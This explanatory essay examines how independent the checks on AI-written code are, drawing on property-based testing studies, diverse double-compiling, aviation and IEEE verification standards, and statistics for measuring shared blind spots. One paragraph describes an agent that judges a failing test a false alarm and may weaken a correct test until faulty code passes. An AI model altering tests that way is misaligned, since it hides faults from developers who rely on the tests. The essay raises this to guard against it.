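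In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried the same agent on ten larger programs, including the machine-learning library PyTorch, the database PostgreSQL, and the compilers GCC and Clang. Many take inputs in their own language, so the model had to write generators of valid database queries or C programs. The tests led to 180 bug reports. Other people had separately reported 44 of the bugs after the models' training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 reports, fixed 23 of those bugs and rejected three reports.

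In 78% of the tests, the properties came from the program's documentation, which gave the model a source other than its own idea of correct behaviour. The oracle compared the output with another run or another implementation in 41% of the tests. Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results that only a documented property could reveal, so tools that look for crashes would have missed them.

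The agent also found 4 crashes in the compilers, none of which the specialised tools had found. Two of those tools, MetaMut and GrayC, found 23 and 4 crashes respectively. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the specialised tools' inputs with properties that a model extracts from the documentation.

Some documented properties are hard to test because the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. For instance, a test had to exceed one of the limits of cronie, a scheduling program, to reveal how cronie had interpreted a line in a schedule.

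Shared mistakes can also return when the agent investigates a failed test. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it changes the test and runs it again. This step is necessary because many failures come from invalid inputs or from testing for properties the program was never meant to have. But if the model shares the programmer's misunderstanding, it may weaken a correct test until the faulty code passes. Neither study measured this for code that the same model had written. A developer can guard against it by keeping the original test and asking someone else to approve the change.

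### A check whose assumptions are exact

In his work on diverse double-compiling, David A. Wheeler states exactly which mistakes a check and the code it checks must not share, which most people arguing for independence leave unspecified. He presented the technique in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It checks whether a compiler's executable, the file that runs, matches its source code.

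The question is difficult because people often use a compiler to compile its own next version. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler's executable could insert a hidden change whenever it compiled the compiler's source code, even if that source code contained no trace of it. He was describing deliberate sabotage, but an accidental error can persist in the same way.

Call the suspect executable A, its source code S, and a second compiler T. The check has three steps:

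1. Compile S with T to produce a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S with X to produce another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

X and A will usually contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both correctly implement S, they should behave the same way and so produce identical output when they compile S. Since A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with itself, Y should be identical to A. If it is, A matches its source code.

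The argument holds only if T translates S correctly. T can still have faults that affect other programs, run slowly, or produce inefficient code. S must also have a definite meaning in a language that T supports, and compiling it twice must give the same result. If the compiler writes the current time into its output, for example, the files will differ even when nothing is wrong. The computer and the tools that run the steps must not alter the result either.

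A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. If S treats large unsigned numbers as signed, as Claude's C compiler did, both X and A will contain the mistake and can still match. Wheeler's method therefore requires only that one program be translated independently, not that the compiler be designed independently.

A developer can describe other checks just as narrowly. For a second matrix function, the useful assumption is that it doesn't leave out the same terms as the first. Having a different model write it is only a reason to hope that this assumption is true.

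### What safety standards require

Safety standards mostly specify independence in terms of people and organisations. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, dates from 2011. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous, and requires independence for some of them:

| Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
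| Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 26 | 2 |

For those objectives, the person who verifies an item, such as a requirement or a piece of code, must not be the person who wrote it. The rule doesn't settle what happens when two engineers use the same AI model, one to write the code and the other to write its tests. They would be different people, but their work could still contain the same mistake.

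George Romanski, who served on the committee behind DO-178C, explained in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014) that the standard also requires tests to come from the requirements. Generating them from the code violates the standard, he said, because such tests may check what the code does instead of what it should do. Engineers still measure how much of the code the tests run, but they use the result to look for missing requirements, missing tests or unintended behaviour. Applied to AI models, this rule would keep the code out of the session that writes the tests.

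DO-178C also urges caution about using several versions of a program. Ashmore and colleagues report that it warns of errors the versions share from earlier stages, such as those from a common set of requirements, and notes that engineers usually can't measure how different two versions are. Engineers therefore normally treat extra versions as additional protection and don't relax their other checks because of them.

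IEEE 1012, a general standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into three parts. IEEE (2005) explains them in an annex to the 2004 edition:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the software, and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
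- Financial independence means that the developers' organisation doesn't control the budget for checking.

A current edition, IEEE (2024), covers systems, software and hardware. In *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the 2004 edition, with exceptions, for safety software in nuclear power plants. NASA's *SWE-141* requires checks of the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight, to have all three kinds of independence.

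The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. A team that works alongside the developers reports faster but risks unconsciously approving the group's mistakes.

Ghanem argues that the three kinds of independence no longer imply that mistakes are independent. Two organisations can have separate staff, managers and budgets but license the same model. This is a strong objection to relying on organisational separation. Managerial and financial independence still serve their original purpose, however, because a checker with its own budget can refuse to approve a late project, whichever model it uses.

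The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 contains a rule that could cover shared models. If developers and checkers share a tool, the checkers should test it to make sure its errors can't hide errors in the software. The annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. A model that its vendor replaces every few months hardly has such a history, so a sensible reading of the rule would require testing an AI model that both developers and checkers use.

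A similar rule applies to some tools used for aircraft software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), which is not official guidance, explains that at the two strictest levels, the people who build a tool should not write the cases used to verify that it works in the setting where engineers will use it.

According to Parasoft, which sells testing tools, the committee behind the MISRA coding rules for C and C++ holds AI-written code to the same standards as human-written code, without the allowances it makes for conventional code generators. The committee also requires automatic code analysis, peer review and unit tests, which test small parts of a program. These requirements set a minimum amount of checking, but they don't by themselves make the checks independent, because the model that wrote the code could also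 write its unit tests. *Culture Clashes* (2026) warns that language models remain prone to errors and may produce work that falls short of the requirements for safety-critical systems.

### How a team could measure dependence

A team can measure how much two checks overlap by running both on the same known faults. These should be faults that its models made, since models may notice planted faults more easily. Konstantinou and colleagues collected faults by running AI-written programs against trusted tests, and a team could do the same with tasks like its own. It could add faults revealed by users or later repairs. To estimate everyday performance, it should keep both easy and hard faults.

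The team then records which faults each check misses. Suppose the first check misses 40 of 100 faults and the second misses 50. If the misses were independent, about 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 faults would get past both checks. If 32 actually do, that is 1.6 times as many as expected.

Chance can account for some of the difference. When two checks miss *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* faults, the standard deviation of the number that both miss is, from the formula of Nogueira and colleagues,

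√(*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))).

Here it is about 2.5. The excess of 12 is almost five standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The faults must come from somewhere other than the two checks. If the team knew only about the 68 faults that at least one check had found, it would see no joint misses. A common method estimates the total number of faults by multiplying the numbers that each check found and dividing by the number that both found. Here that gives 60 × 50 / 42, or about 71, which would leave only three faults undiscovered. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the checks are independent, and 32 faults actually remain.

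Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence between code and its check by dividing the check's miss rate on the author's own faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. Suppose model A's tests miss 60% of A's faults and 30% of model B's. The ratio of 2 suggests that A's tests share blind spots with A's code, but A's faults might also be harder to find. If B's tests miss 80% of A's faults and 40% of B's, they too miss A's faults twice as often, so there is no sign of a blind spot specific to A's tests.

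A team can allow for this by dividing the product of the two models' miss rates on their own faults by the product of their miss rates on each other's faults. In this example, (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.8) = 1. A value clearly above 1 would show that the models miss their own faults more often than their skill and the difficulty of the faults can explain.

### How many faults does the measurement need?

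Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults, and a team wants to know whether they miss twice as many together as independence predicts. Among *N* faults, independence predicts 0.04*N* joint misses, with a standard deviation of about 0.16√*N*. If the true rate is 8%, the excess is 0.04*N*, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.196√*N*. A statistical test that wrongly reports dependence 5% of the time has an 80% chance of detecting this excess if

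0.04*N* = 1.96 × 0.16√*N* + 0.84 × 0.196√*N*,

which gives *N* ≈ 143. The same calculation for better checks gives much larger numbers:

| Share of faults that each check misses | Share that both miss if independent | Faults needed to detect twice that share | Programs needed if 1 in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | about 140 | about 14,000 |
| 10% | 1% | about 770 | about 77,000 |
| 5% | 0.25% | about 3,500 | about 350,000 |

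These numbers assume that the faults are unrelated. Eighteen copies of the circle fault would count as little more than one, because a check that misses it in one program will probably miss it in the others. A team should therefore count distinct mistakes and draw them from many tasks.

A small sample with no joint misses is also weak evidence that two checks are independent. If at least one check catches each of 300 faults, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that both checks would miss the same fault less than about 1% of the time. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of faults would both miss 0.25%, so the result would not show that the checks are independent.

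AI models make it practical to generate thousands of faulty programs, but someone still needs trusted answers to tell which programs are faulty. Benchmarks supply those answers for small tasks, which may not represent a team's own work. Models also change often, so a measurement on one version may not hold for the next.

### When is a dependent check good enough?

Making a check independent costs money, and a check that shares some of the code's mistakes can still find others. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and tests written by the same model catch a quarter of the faulty ones for 10 cents per program. The tests find five faults at $2 each. If a human then reviews all 100 programs for $50 each and catches half of the remaining 15 faults, each fault found costs about $670. The tests are almost always worth running, but the review is worthwhile only if an undetected fault would cost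 more than that.

Automatic checks can also be useful without human judgement during the search, even if they share blind spots. Ghanem reports that AI-based systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws with no human help in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, and the average cost was about $152 per task.

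Ghanem suggests basing the amount of autonomy on the consequences of a mistake, whether people can reverse it, how quickly they must act, how easily they can verify the result, and whether attackers are likely to exploit it. By these criteria, tests from the model that wrote the code may be enough for a prototype, a private script whose output the user will inspect, or a change that a team releases to a few users and can withdraw immediately.

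Dependent checks are not enough when the first failure could cause serious harm, or when nobody would notice a wrong answer. They also become dangerous if a team treats passing them as a reason to drop a different check. In the example above, passing the tests lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 16%, so it is a poor reason to cancel the review of an important program.

### How many checks can people write or audit?

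Most of the stronger ways to separate a check from the code need human time, which is limited. Suppose a team's agents make 200 changes a day, 1% of them faulty, and its developers can carefully audit 20 of them. If the developers choose changes at random and catch half of the faults in them, they will find an average of one fault every ten working days. At that rate, collecting the 140 faults needed to compare two fairly weak checks would take more than five years. Choosing risky changes would find faults faster, but the sample would no longer represent all the team's code.

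The studies of AI-written properties ran into the same limit, because models can generate possible failures faster than people can decide whether they are real. The Python agent produced 984 bug reports, according to Naziri and colleagues, and the researchers reviewed a sample of 50. In the later study, maintainers had not yet responded to 68 of the 136 non-duplicate reports.

People can get more from their time by checking things that apply to many programs. A well-chosen property can test every later version of a function, whereas a review covers only the version the reviewer read. Naziri and colleagues needed about half an hour, with a model's help, to write the code connecting the tests to each kind of system, and two programs could then share that code. The model wrote the properties and generators itself.

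Someone still has to find out whether those properties catch faults. One quick way is to run them on programs with known faults, such as the two faulty matrix functions. This shows that doubling A is a weak test without anyone inspecting thousands of outputs. But the person who chooses the faulty programs also has blind spots, so the collection should include faults that earlier checks missed and that appeared only in use.
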